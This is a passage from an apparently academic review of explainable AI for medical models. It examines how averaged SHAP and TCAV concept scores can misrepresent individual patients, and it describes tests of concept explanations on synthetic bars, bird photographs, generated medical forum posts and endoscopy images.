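Signed means have a further problem, which depends on the baseline. Many published contributions are SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) values. SHAP computes an input's contribution as the change in the model's expected output when that input's value becomes known, averaged over different sets of other inputs that are already known. The baseline is the average prediction over the population, and a patient's contributions add up exactly to the difference between the patient's prediction and that average, as the review *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) explains.

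In a linear model, the SHAP value of concept $j$ in patient $i$ is just its weight times the patient's distance from the average, $w_j(c_{ij}-\bar c_j)$. Averaging over the same patients gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_j\,(c_{ij}-\bar c_j)=w_j\,(\bar c_j-\bar c_j)=0$$

For every concept, whatever its weight, the contributions from patients with more of the concept than average cancel out those from patients with less. The signed mean therefore can't distinguish a concept that decides most predictions from one that the model barely uses.

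If the model is linear, using this baseline changes the contributions of A and B. Concept A had the same contribution in everyone, so every patient is at the average and A now contributes 0 to each of them. B contributes +3.8 in its five patients and −0.2 in the other 95, so its absence is now weak evidence against the disease. C doesn't change, because its mean was already zero. The mean absolute values are now 0 for A, 0.38 for B and 2 for C, so B now ranks above A even though the model and the patients are the same.

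Signed means are useless in this setting, so it makes sense that people turned to absolute values. In a linear model, a concept's mean absolute contribution is the size of its weight times the patients' average distance from the concept's mean, so it depends partly on who the patients are. Two hospitals could run the same model and get different concept rankings because a condition used as a concept is common at one and rare at the other.

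The absolute value also removes the direction of the effect, which the model's weight retains. For example, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, trained a linear classifier to label film reviews as positive or negative from features inside GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They then increased 116 of these features, which are concept-like directions from a sparse autoencoder, one at a time and recorded how GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. The classifier's weights had a rank correlation of 0.41 with these signed changes, compared with −0.05 for the averaged SHAP values.

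The zero-mean result may explain much of that difference. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged over 2,000 sentences and used 100 others as the baseline. In a linear classifier, the signed average is then only the weight times a chance difference between the two sets of sentences.

In a nonlinear model, the total contribution of all concepts must average to zero over patients, but the signed mean of a single concept needn't be zero. Even a mean absolute value of exactly zero doesn't prove that the model ignores a concept. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows this with a function of two features whose data all lie on a ring. The function depends on the first feature, but that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring.

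This can happen because the usual form of SHAP combines one case's values for some features with other cases' values for the rest. Many of these combinations lie off the ring, where no real case exists, and the function's values there can cancel out the feature's effect. The error is already present in every local explanation and carries over to the average. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found their example with an optimisation program, so it proves that the failure is possible but does not show how often it occurs. They also prove that the inference is safe if the analyst shuffles each column of the data separately before computing and averaging the SHAP values, so that the average also covers the unrealistic combinations.

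### Why a patient differs from the summary

When a concept contributes nothing for a patient, the most common reason is that the patient doesn't have it. B contributes nothing in 95 patients, whatever its average contribution over the group.

Absent features also mattered in Xie and Al-Moubayed's experiment. For each of 100 sentences, they took the 20 features with the largest SHAP values in that sentence and the 20 with the largest averages, and removed each feature to see how much the language model's output changed. With the linear classifier, the rank correlation with the size of these effects was 0.41 for the sentence's own values and −0.27 for the averages. Many of the features with high averages were inactive in the sentence, so removing them did nothing. When the comparison covered only active features, the sentence's own values no longer had an advantage in ranking effects by size.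 Much of this error is therefore easy to prevent in a medical model, because a doctor or a concept detector can check whether the patient has the finding.

A concept can also be rare but strong. An average contribution of 0.2 could mean 4 in 5% of patients and 0 in the rest, or 0.2 in every patient. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes this problem as conflating the magnitude of an effect with its prevalence, and plots every person's contribution as a separate point to avoid it. In a model that predicts mortality, these plots had long tails to the right for many medical test values, because a few people had results far outside the normal range that greatly raised their predicted risk. The tails never stretched to the left, because there are many more ways to die abnormally early than to live abnormally long. If this pattern is general in medicine, averages will tend to understate the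 findings that put a small number of patients in serious danger.

Sometimes a concept is present in a patient but has the opposite of its usual effect because it interacts with another concept. For example, redness might raise a model's score for inflammation in most images but lower it where a fresh biopsy site explains the redness. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) identifies such interactions as the usual cause of aggregation bias. In its example, a model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day has a different effect on working days than on weekends and holidays, but the average curve over all days does not show this difference.

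An earlier paper, *REPID*, by Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), contains a simulation simple enough to check by hand. Apart from random noise, the outcome is

$$f=0.2x_1-8x_2+8x_2\,[x_1>0]+16x_2\,[x_3=0]$$

where a square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Each condition is true in half the cases, independently of the other. The effect of raising $x_2$ by one unit is therefore −8, 0, +8 or +16, with a quarter of the cases in each group. The average effect is +4, which isn't the effect in any case at all. For a quarter of the cases it even has the wrong sign.

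*REPID* also proves that only interactions cause this kind of disagreement. If $x_2$ doesn't interact with anything, raising it changes the output by the same amount in every case, so the average effect describes everyone. But the theorem is about the effect of changing a feature, and a contribution also depends on how much of the concept the patient has. So contributions can differ widely even in a linear model with no interactions, as B's do. Both papers develop ways to divide patients into groups with similar effects, which deals with the interactions.

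Finally, the summary may leave the patient out. TCAV covers every case labelled with the class. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a paper on attacks against concept explanations, averages sensitivities over the cases that the model assigns to the class. When Schrouff and colleagues evaluated global scores, they used only true positives, which are cases that both the label and the model assign to the class, to separate the model's mistakes from those of the explanation method. That is sensible for testing a method, but it excludes healthy patients whom the model wrongly flags and sick patients whom it overlooks.

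Suppose the five patients for whom concept B contributes are all healthy people whom the model wrongly flagged. A summary over true positives would give B a score of zero on every measure, including the largest contribution. B would be missing from the global explanation even though it caused all five errors. The doctor can't adjust for this when she sees a patient, because she doesn't yet know whether the prediction is correct.

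### Four summaries of an income model and a mortality model

Okeson and colleagues compared four summary statistics on two trained models and interviewed developers about the results. One model predicts from 1994 US census data whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. The other predicts a person's risk of dying, relative to the typical risk, from health survey data that include blood tests and blood pressure. Both models use measured features such as age, not concepts that a network has to recognise, but the summaries are computed the same way for concepts because they need only a list of contributions for each person.

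They ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value, the default in the standard SHAP software, and by three other measures. The range is the difference between a feature's highest and lowest contribution. The typical range is the difference between the 95th and 5th percentiles, which leaves out extreme cases. The frequency in the top three is the share of people for whom the feature has one of the three largest contributions, regardless of sign.

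In the income model, capital gain (profit from selling assets) ranked third by mean absolute value, at 0.73. Yet it was among the top three features for only 20% of people, so presenting it as one of the three main reasons for everyone's prediction would be wrong for the other 80%. Hours worked per week had a much lower mean absolute value, 0.43, but was in the top three for 34%. Most people have no capital gains, so this feature shows concept B's pattern in real data, with a very large effect on a minority.

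Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people had exceptionally high losses. A developer who looked only at the default ranking would probably not have examined it. In the mortality model, red and white blood cell counts both had large ranges, but only the white cell count ranked highly on typical range. Okeson and colleagues infer that the white cell count matters for a larger part of the population, while the red cell count's large range may be due to outliers.

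Even the typical range can miss a concept that contributes in only a few patients. In the example of 100 patients, C has a typical range of 4, but B's is close to zero because its five patients lie exactly at the 5% cut-off. None of the four statistics shows whether a concept raises or lowers a given patient's risk. All four would be the same for C if it raised the risk in the fifty patients whose risk it now lowers, and lowered it in those whose risk it now raises.

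### Why counting signs adds a further fault

TCAV records the direction of a concept's contribution in each patient but not its size. In the example, A scores 100% because it makes a small positive contribution in every patient, while B scores only 5%. Schrouff and colleagues observed something similar in a network that recognises photographs of basketball. The ball, hoop, floor and jersey all had a TCAV score of 1, whereas averages of their own measure, integrated conceptual sensitivity, ranked the ball first and the hoop second. TCAV scores were also high for the players' perceived race (0.91) and gender (0.85), although the integrated scores for both were indistinguishable from those of CAVs trained on shuffled labels.

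*E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) proves that the TCAV score must be 0 or 1 when only a linear step follows the chosen layer, as in the endoscopy model of Storås and colleagues.

Counting signs also makes the score unstable. A CAV depends on which example images the analyst uses, so each sensitivity contains random error. This error doesn't matter when a patient's true sensitivity is well above zero, but when it is close to zero, a tiny error can flip the sign and change whether the patient is counted as positive.

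Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, worked out what happens as the analyst adds random comparison images while keeping the concept images fixed. The variances of the CAV and of each patient's sensitivity fall in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images. In most of their experiments, which covered images, tables, text and models that combine images with text, the variance of the TCAV score fell at first and then levelled off. They attribute this to cases on or near the boundary between positive and negative sensitivity, which keep switching sides even when the CAV is almost exact.

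Schnoor and colleagues let the concept examples vary as well and model the error as a normal distribution. In their model, a case with a true sensitivity of $\mu$ gets a positive sign with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise from a single example and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. If $\mu$ is exactly zero, the probability is 0.5 for any $N$, and the vote remains a coin toss however many examples the analyst collects. If $\mu$ is merely small, more examples do help eventually. For a sensitivity of one hundredth of $\sigma$, the chance of a positive sign is 53% with 40 examples, 58% with 400 and 84% with 10,000. Concept collections are usually much smaller than that. A typical concept in one widely used image collection has about 50 examples, according to Wenkmann and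 Garreau.

If concept B's contributions in the example are true sensitivities, 95 patients have a sensitivity of exactly zero. In practice, the calculation would return small positive or negative numbers for them. These errors can be strongly correlated because all 95 values come from the same CAV. In the extreme case, they all have the same sign, and B's score is 5% in a run where they are negative and 100% in a run where they are positive.

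Researchers disagree somewhat about the remedy. Aslam and colleagues attribute the variance to the type of classifier that produces the CAV, and they reduced the variance by using a classifier less sensitive to noise. A better classifier should leave fewer cases with sensitivities close enough to zero to change sign, but it can't settle the sign of a sensitivity that is actually zero. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random images among several runs and averaging the scores, because the variance falls in proportion to $1/s$ with $s$ independent runs.

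Schnoor and colleagues advise against splitting the examples. Each run then has fewer of them, so its CAV is noisier and the average score moves towards 0.5. They propose training one CAV on all the examples and replacing the yes-or-no vote with a graded one:

$$\alpha\text{-TCAV}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right)$$

Here $S_i$ is the sensitivity of case $i$, $\tau_i$ is the standard deviation of its random error, and $m$ is the number of cases in the class. A sensitivity far above zero counts as almost 1, one far below as almost 0, and one at zero as a half. A larger $\kappa$ makes the transition sharper, and a very large $\kappa$ gives the original TCAV score. With $\kappa=1$, each case counts as the estimated probability that its true sensitivity is positive. With $\kappa=1/\sqrt{s-1}$, the score has the same expected value as an average over $s$ runs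 and no larger variance.

Grading the vote reduces its variation, but only to a limited extent. Under the normal model, the original vote for an exactly neutral case has a standard deviation of 0.50, which averaging over five runs reduces to 0.22. The graded vote has a standard deviation of 0.18 with the matching $\kappa$ of one half, and 0.29 with $\kappa=1$. With $\kappa=1$, the vote is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, however many examples are used, because the transition becomes sharper as the error shrinks.

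On bird photographs, the graded scores varied less between runs than the original scores but ranked the concepts in almost the same order. Using graded scores is therefore unlikely to change published TCAV rankings of clearly separated concepts much, and it helps most with borderline concepts.

The graded vote improves the estimate for the group but doesn't recover information about individual patients. In the example, the expected score is 52.5% for B, from five full votes and 95 half votes, and 50% for C. From these scores, a reader couldn't tell a concept that is decisive in five patients and irrelevant to the rest from one that matters to everybody but in opposite directions. Looking at each patient's graded vote wouldn't solve this either, because it measures confidence in the sign, so sensitivities of 0.5 and 4 both count as nearly 1 if the error is small.

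### What aggregates do better

The arithmetic so far has treated each patient's contribution as correct, but in practice it is an estimate. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* warns that SHAP explanations can be unstable for patients near a decision boundary, who are often the patients a doctor is unsure about. Averaging reduces this noise. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1 in each patient, the mean over 100 patients has a standard error of 0.1.

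The average contribution over patients can be a more accurate estimate of one patient's contribution than that patient's own explanation. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the variance of the error in a single estimate. A patient's own estimate then has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$, while the average over $n$ patients has a mean squared error of $\text{Var}(\phi)+\varepsilon^2/n$, where $\text{Var}(\phi)$ is the variance of the true contributions between patients. With many patients, the average is more accurate if $\text{Var}(\phi)$ is smaller than $\varepsilon^2$.

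For concept A, the average is more accurate than the per-patient estimates as soon as they contain any noise. For C, the standard deviation of the noise would have to exceed 2, which is the size of the contributions. For B, the threshold is about 0.9, but the average is then more accurate only for the 95 patients without the concept, and it is still wrong by 3.8 for the other five.

Xie and Al-Moubayed's results are consistent with this. Among the features active in a sentence, the averages ranked effect sizes at least as well as the sentence's own SHAP values did. With the linear classifier, the correlations were 0.29 for the averages and 0.20 for the local values, a difference that could be due to chance. With a small neural network, they were 0.37 and 0.08, and the averages did better in about three out of four sentences.

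The averages, however, tended to get the direction of a feature's effect wrong. Their correlations with the actual effects were −0.31 and −0.44, compared with 0.14 and 0.09 for the local values. The local explanations were better, but their correlations were still too low to reliably show whether a feature raised or lowered a prediction. The correlations may be weak partly because the SHAP values explain a classifier trained on the language model's features, while removing features tests the effect on the language model's own output.

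Averaging removes noise only if the errors are independent and keep their signs. If all the contributions come from the same faulty CAV or an unsuitable baseline, every patient has a similar error, and averaging does not remove it. Taking absolute values first prevents positive and negative errors from cancelling. With a noise level of 1, a concept that contributes nothing to any patient gets a mean absolute value of 0.8. The mean absolute value of concept A rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and that of B from 0.2 to 0.96, so noise alone ranks B above A and makes the concept with no contribution look nearly as important as either.

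Aggregates are the right answer to questions about the model rather than individual patients. A developer deciding whether to retrain a network needs to know if it relies on surgical instruments across thousands of images. Wu and colleagues could not have discovered from one scan that their classifiers relied on calcified arteries.

An aggregate that keeps the whole distribution can also put a local explanation in context. Schrouff and colleagues plotted the scores of 100 zebra photographs and marked single images on the plot. In a close-up, "striped" contributed more than was typical for the class. In a photograph taken from far away, the stripes contributed less and the animal's resemblance to a horse contributed more. The same plot for the hundred patients would show one column at 0.5 for A, a tall column at 0 with five patients far to the right for B, and two equal columns on either side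 of zero for C.

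## Tests of concept explanations against known answers

Errors in the explanation of a real patient's prediction are hard to detect because nobody knows for certain which findings the network used. A doctor can confirm that an image shows a polyp, but not that the network flagged the image because of the polyp. Researchers therefore test explanation methods in settings where they control the correct answer. They build data in which a concept can't help the model, change one concept and record how the prediction changes, or hide the part of an image where a concept appears.

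### Bars whose colour doesn't matter

The simplest of these tests is an experiment by Schrouff and colleagues with red and green bars. The network only had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and it classified every test image correctly. Colour was unrelated to orientation, so a good global explanation would have given orientation a high score and colour none. TCAV nevertheless rated colour as significant in two of three layers.

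The sensitivities to colour were smaller than those to orientation. The TCAV score doesn't reflect this difference because it counts only their signs. Moving the activations from red towards green raised the network's score for "vertical" in the first two layers but lowered it in the third. A trained network probably has a slight slope along almost any direction, and if the slope has the same sign in most images, the TCAV score is near 0 or 1. When Schrouff and colleagues recomputed the CAVs from resampled examples, the scores of irrelevant concepts flipped between these extremes.

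Integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS) came much closer to the right answer. With a black image as the baseline, ICS was near zero for colour. For orientation, it was about +0.5 in images of vertical bars and −0.5 in images of horizontal bars.

The known answer in this experiment comes from the design of the data, not from inspecting the network. Perfect accuracy shows that colour never caused a wrong classification on the test images, but the network may still respond to it slightly. TCAV's signs could therefore accurately describe a tiny effect, and it would be a mistake to read a significant score as evidence that the concept is important.

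### Objects pasted onto scenes

Schrouff and colleagues used the model contrast score, a measure from earlier work, to quantify how well a global score separates relevant concepts from irrelevant ones. It compares the same concept in two models. Model $F_1$ has the concept as one of its targets, and model $F_2$ has a task for which the concept is irrelevant. If $T_k(F)$ is the concept's global score for class $k$ in model $F$, the contrast is

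$$\text{MCS}_C=T_C(F_1)-\max_k T_k(F_2)$$

For the orientation concept, network $F_1$ predicts orientation and network $F_2$ predicts colour. Both scores cover only images that the relevant model classified correctly.

The ideal contrast for TCAV is 0.5, because a relevant concept should score 1 and an irrelevant one should score 0.5, which means that half the signs are positive. If the irrelevant concept happens to score 1, the contrast is 0, as if the concept mattered equally to both models, and if it scores 0, the contrast is 1. With ICS, an irrelevant concept should score 0, so a larger contrast is better. Because the two methods have different scales, each contrast is meaningful only relative to its own method's ideal.

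A harder version of the test uses photographs of objects from ten classes pasted onto ten kinds of scene. The 90,000 training images are balanced so that the object does not predict the scene. One network is trained to classify the object and another to classify the scene. With both the bars and the photographs, TCAV usually gave irrelevant concepts a score near 0 or 1, so its contrast was not ideal. ICS consistently gave irrelevant concepts scores near zero and relevant ones positive scores.

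A score near zero can also result from a poor CAV. In a high-dimensional layer, many directions separate a small set of concept images from the rest, and most of them have little to do with how the network uses the concept. When Schrouff and colleagues reduced the example images per dimension from 30 to 0.1 in the bar experiment, the contrast for ICS fell from 45% to 15%. In larger networks with few examples, some values dropped below 0.1%. Adding flipped and recoloured copies of the example images improved the contrast in most layers.

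Medical studies are likely to run into this problem. Storås and colleagues used example sets of 45 images, which gave a ratio of about 0.02. They didn't calculate ICS, but if they had, a score near zero for "polyp" could have meant that the model ignored polyps or that the CAV was poor.

The contrast score tests only global explanations. The bar experiment includes a few examples of single images for which ICS gave the expected answer, but it does not report an error rate for them.

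### Reference effects for language models

A stronger test supplies the correct size of a concept's effect, both for each case and on average. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) do this for text classifiers. They generate the texts themselves, so they can produce a second version of any text with one concept changed.

One of their three datasets consists of posts to a medical forum, from which a model has to predict migraine, sinusitis or influenza. Each invented patient has seven symptoms, and each symptom is absent (0), mild (1) or strong (2). Equations determine the symptoms from the disease, from other symptoms and from random noise. For headache, the equation is

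$$H=\text{round}\big(0.7\,[\text{migraine}]+0.4\,[\text{sinusitis}]+0.3\,L+0.3\,N+\varepsilon\big)$$

where $L$ is sensitivity to light, $N$ is nasal congestion, $\varepsilon$ is the patient's noise term, and the result can't go below 0 or above 2. A language model, GPT-4o, then writes the post from the symptom values, an invented persona and a narrative template taken from real posts. It writes without random sampling, so the same inputs should always produce the same post.

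To find the effect of a symptom, Toker and colleagues keep the patient's noise terms, persona and template, change the symptom, recalculate everything that depends on it and have GPT-4o write the post again. The result is a structural counterfactual, the post this patient would have written if that one symptom had been different. Suppose a patient with influenza has mild congestion, no sensitivity to light and a noise term of zero. The sum for headache is 0.3, which rounds to no headache. With strong sensitivity to light, the sum is 0.9, which rounds to a mild headache, so the new post mentions that too.

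The local reference effect is the difference between the model's predictions for the two posts:

$$\text{effect}(x)=f(x_{\text{changed}})-f(x)$$

It has one number for each disease. The average over patients is the global reference effect.

This reference is a total effect, so the effect it gives for sensitivity to light includes the change due to the headache. An explanation that measured only the model's response to the words about light would get a worse score, even if it correctly described how the model processed the post. The rewriting can also change details unrelated to symptoms. In one published pair, the version without mild weakness has an extra sentence about how fulfilling the patient finds their job. Human raters still found the pairs plausible, giving those in the disease dataset an average of 4.6 out of 5.

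### Separate scores for local and global explanations

Toker and colleagues score local explanations in two ways. The error distance measures how far an explanation's estimate is from the reference effect, so zero is perfect. Order-faithfulness measures how often the explanation correctly ranks two concept changes by their effect on a class. It is 1 for a perfect explanation and about 0.5 for random guesses. Both compare the explanation with the reference for each text before averaging.

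For global explanations, the tests check only the ranking of the concepts. The reference ranking comes from averaging each concept's signed effects over all texts, then taking absolute values and summing over the classes. Opposite effects in different patients therefore cancel out, so a global explanation could match the reference perfectly and still be wrong about a symptom's effect in every patient.

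The most successful methods used matching. To estimate how dizziness affects the prediction for one patient, they find three existing posts that are similar to the patient's but report a different level of dizziness, and compare the model's predictions. The best version measured similarity with a network trained on the same prediction task as the models. Across all three datasets, which also cover job applications and violence against nurses, its local explanations had an average error distance of 0.34 and an order-faithfulness of 0.74. It also had the highest average global score in each dataset.

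The results for the disease dataset alone were as follows.

| Method | Local error distance | Local order-faithfulness | Global order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching with a network trained on the task | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Matching on general text similarity | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Erasing the concept from the activations | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
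| Rewriting the text with a language model | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| ConceptSHAP | not tested | not tested | 0.33 |

The figures for erasure and ConceptSHAP cover three models, and the others cover five.

ConceptSHAP uses Shapley values to divide a model's predictive performance among concepts. Toker and colleagues represented each concept by a vector trained as in TCAV. They evaluated this combination only globally because they regard both TCAV and ConceptSHAP as describing a concept's influence over a dataset, not on a single input. On average, ConceptSHAP correctly ordered only seven of the 21 possible pairs of the seven symptoms, which is worse than guessing. This may be partly because ConceptSHAP measures contributions to performance, and a symptom can change predictions a lot without making them more accurate. The test doesn't cover ordinary TCAV scores or ICS.

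The advantage of matching depends partly on the test. The best matching method used a version of the DeBERTa network, and one of the five models was also a DeBERTa network trained on the same task. For that model, the error distance averaged 0.16 across the three datasets, compared with 0.48 for GPT-4o. Matching also uses posts from the same generator that produced the reference texts. On an earlier benchmark of restaurant reviews that people had edited by hand, rewriting with a language model did better than matching. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well there because they edit texts much as people do.

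A method can be good at one kind of explanation and poor at the other, even for the same model. For the T5 model on the disease dataset, a matching method that used a general-purpose network got 66% of local comparisons right but ordered only eight of the 21 symptom pairs correctly in the global ranking. For the Llama model, matching on general text similarity ordered 20 of the 21 pairs correctly, but its local score was only 0.65. The local and global scores compare different things, so the gap between them doesn't measure aggregation bias. But a developer who had validated only the global ranking for Llama would have overestimated how reliable the explanations were for individual patients.

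### Concepts that aren't in the image

For images, a more basic check is whether the image contains the concept named in the explanation. Aysel and colleagues applied this check to post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which add a bottleneck of concept values to an already trained network. Each value measures how far the image's activations extend along that concept's CAV, and a linear classifier uses the values to make a prediction. The test images came from CUB, which has about 11,800 photographs of 200 bird species, with labels for 112 concepts such as "black throat".

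Their global importance metric compares a concept's weights with the labels. For concept $j$, it takes the row of weights $\theta_j$ and the row of labels $V_j$, each with one entry per species, and calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{global importance metric}_j=\frac{\theta_j\cdot V_j}{\|\theta_j\|\,\|V_j\|}$$

The result is 1 if the two rows point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. One other version replaces the weights with the average concept values of correctly classified images, and another uses these averages multiplied by the weights. The scores varied widely, and many were negative. With the weights alone, "black eye" scored −0.63.

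An explanation can be correct and still get a negative score, because the classifier's predictions depend only on differences between the species' scores. Suppose three species all have black eyes, so the labels are (1, 1, 1), and the classifier's weights for "black eye" are (1, −1, −1). The cosine between the labels and weights is −0.33. Adding 2 to every weight gives (3, 1, 1) and raises the cosine to 0.87, but the predictions don't change because every species' score rises by the same amount. A concept's contribution to a single class score has the same ambiguity. *DDxBasis* avoids it by reporting the concept's contribution to the difference between two classes.

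The concept existence metric tests local explanations. For each image, Aysel and colleagues ranked the concepts by their value times their weight for the predicted species, then calculated what share of the top one, three or five were present according to the labels. The top concept was present in only 55.4% of correctly classified images and 49.3% of all test images. Of the top five concepts, 45.8% were present in correctly classified images and 41.2% in all test images.

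In one photograph of an American redstart, the top-ranked concept was "white throat", but the bird's throat is black. "Black throat" was also in the top five. An equivalent error in endoscopy would be an explanation that includes "polyp" for a patient who has none.

The absence of some of these concepts may be legitimate evidence. Concept values and weights can both be negative in this kind of model, so the lack of a white throat could count in favour of a redstart. The existence metric treats such a case as a failure, but it would be one only if the explanation showed the reader "white throat" instead of "no white throat".

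When Aysel and colleagues ranked concepts by value alone, the top concept was present in 85.4% of correctly classified images, so the values were a fairly good guide to what was in the picture. But ranking concepts by contribution, which is the value multiplied by the weight, put many absent concepts at the top.

The concept location metric tests whether the region where a concept's activation is strongest includes the centre of the relevant body part. When the region covered a twelfth of the image, it included the centre for 13.3% of the top concepts, compared with 8.3% for a region placed at random. When it covered half the image, it included the centre for 59.0%, compared with 50% by chance.

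### Hiding the evidence

An activation map is weak evidence of what a score depends on, because activations at one location in a deep network can reflect distant parts of the image. A more direct test is to hide the body part that a concept refers to and see whether the score falls. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) ran this test on the same bird photographs in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*.

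Researchers built a bottleneck model for identifying bird species in which each concept score comes from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so a score can't depend on the whole bird. They then blurred the body part that each concept described. For concepts about the head, the score fell by an average of 0.755 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the predicted species changed in 49.4% of cases. For concepts about other parts, such as wings and tails, the score fell by only 0.135, and the predicted species changed in 13.9% of cases.

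Many of the scores for wings and tails were based on the head. For each correctly predicted concept, Saralajew and colleagues located the image patch that the prediction was based on. The patch was near the right part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. This happened because the standard version of the dataset gives every training photograph of a species the same concept labels, even if some of the labelled parts aren't visible. A network that recognises the species by its head can therefore predict the colour of a tail that is outside the picture.

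Training on labels for individual photographs reduced the problem. The patch was near the right part for 59% of head concepts and 46% of body concepts, but for only 8% of tail concepts and 4% of leg concepts. These labels are noisy because a single online worker labelled each photograph, and they agree with the species labels for only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Such errors could affect Aysel and colleagues' results too, but they can't explain most of the absent concepts, since ranking by value reached 85.4% on the same labels.

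Saralajew and colleagues also tested a concept embedding model, a common type of bottleneck. Each concept in it has a visible score and a list of internal numbers, and the final prediction uses the internal numbers. Blurring the relevant part of the image lowered the visible score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than blurring a random area did. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. Someone who compared the concept scores before and after blurring would see almost no difference and couldn't explain why the prediction had changed.

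The visible scores also contained less information than the model used. A linear classifier given only these scores identified the species in 69.7% of test images, while the model was right in 76.9%. With labels for individual photographs, the gap was wider, with accuracies of 52.2% and 67.5%. In such a model, even an exact list of the visible scores' contributions would omit part of what produced the prediction.

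The two models differ in their underlying networks, image preparation and score scales, so their score drops aren't directly comparable. It is fairer to compare blurring the right part with blurring a random area within each model. Blurring the right part lowered the score by 0.355 more than blurring a random area for the patch-based model, and by 0.017 more for the concept embedding model.

The problem also occurs outside bird images. Yan and colleagues tested twelve bottleneck designs on six datasets that include household objects, buildings and faces. For each concept present in an image, they drew a window around the strongest evidence and checked whether it touched the correct region. The test was lenient because the window covered about 16% of the image. Even so, the best designs passed for only 56% to 65% of concepts on four of the datasets, and for 88% and 91% on the other two.

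The paper's own model, which also learns from outlines of the correct regions, scored between 83% and 99.9%. Without training on outlines, the same design scored 35 to 81 percentage points lower, although its accuracy in predicting concepts and classes barely changed. High concept accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that a concept score is based on the right evidence. With outlines on just 5% of the training images, the model still beat the best of the other designs on every dataset, which matters for medicine because a doctor's time is expensive.

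### From birds to patients

These experiments show that neither global nor local explanations should be trusted simply because of the method that produced them, though none of the experiments gives an error rate for a medical model. TCAV made an irrelevant colour look significant in a three-layer network trained on a trivial task, and there is no reason to expect it to avoid such errors in a larger network. The bird experiments show that a local explanation can include a concept that is absent from the image, and that the score for a concept that is present can come from the wrong part of the image.

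Success in a simple setting is weak evidence that a method will work on medical images. Colour and orientation were independent by design in the bar images, but findings in patients tend to occur together. An inflamed bowel wall is often red and may also bleed, so a network can use one finding as a substitute for another. Even if ICS correctly assigned no importance to the colour of a bar, it might still fail to separate redness from bleeding.

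Toker and colleagues argue that their invented patients don't need to be realistic, because the test measures how faithfully an explanation describes the model, not whether the model is medically correct. This is a good argument for using the test to expose faulty methods. It is a weaker argument for using the test to choose a method for a hospital, because the matching method relies on finding similar cases, and real medical notes are longer and more varied than posts written from seven symptoms and a template.

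Results for medical images could be better or worse than those for birds. Many errors arose because every photograph of a species had the same labels, and a medical dataset with separate labels for each image would avoid this problem. But it would return if a hospital labelled every image from a patient with ulcerative colitis as "inflamed", including images of healthy sections of bowel. Early lesions can also cover less than 1% of an image, and for regions that small, the three established designs that Yan and colleagues examined more closely found the right place only 39% to 52% of the time.

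Early tests on medical images have a narrower scope. In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) altered regions of retinal photographs and measured how the scores for concepts such as lesions and blood vessels changed. They compared concepts from an image-segmentation model with those from a model that combines images and text. The segmentation model was better at locating concepts. The other model's vessel scores were more faithful, and its scores were more stable with some kinds of image artefact. A single reliability figure would therefore not describe both models, or even all the concepts from one model. The study tests whether a concept score depends on the right part of the retina, which is necessary for a trustworthy contribution, but it doesn't measure how much the concept contributed to a diagnosis.

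A doctor can catch some of these errors by looking at the image, such as when an explanation lists a polyp but the image shows a healthy bowel. But if the image contains a polyp and the "polyp" score came from the instrument beside it, the explanation will look correct. To find that error, someone has to hide the polyp, run the model again and check whether the score falls.

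## Where global and local explanations differ in medical models

In cancer imaging, the most common type of explanation is a heatmap or other visualisation, usually of one patient's scan. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 371 studies of radiology models published between 2017 and 2024. In 305 of them, researchers explained a model after training it. Of these, 163 used visualisations and 111 used scores for input features, such as SHAP values. Only 13 combined different types of explanation, typically feature scores with heatmaps.

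These counts are by method, so they show only roughly how many explanations are global or local. SHAP values, for example, can be used for either. Concept explanations of both kinds are rare. Seven of the 371 studies relied mainly on concepts, prototypes or causal mechanisms, although a separate category of 37 hybrid models also includes some concept bottlenecks.

About half the studies (193) checked their explanations, usually by asking experts. Ten used quantitative measures, but these mostly assessed the model's predictions, not its explanations. Few of these studies could have detected a contradiction between a global and a local explanation of the same model. Storås and colleagues found one in their endoscopy model and ran an experiment to investigate it.

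### Instruments in the endoscopy images

An instrument in an endoscopy image isn't evidence for or against disease, so it shouldn't affect the model's prediction. Storås and colleagues trained their network on 4,828 normal and 2,550 abnormal images, then calculated TCAV scores on a separate set of 50 normal and 50 abnormal images. All 50 normal images and 20 of the abnormal ones came from a dataset of instrument images. The other 30 abnormal images came from a dataset of polyp images.

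The example images for "instrument" were balanced so that polyps were equally common in the sets with and without instruments, to keep the CAV from picking up polyps by accident. TCAV showed no significant effect of instruments on either class.

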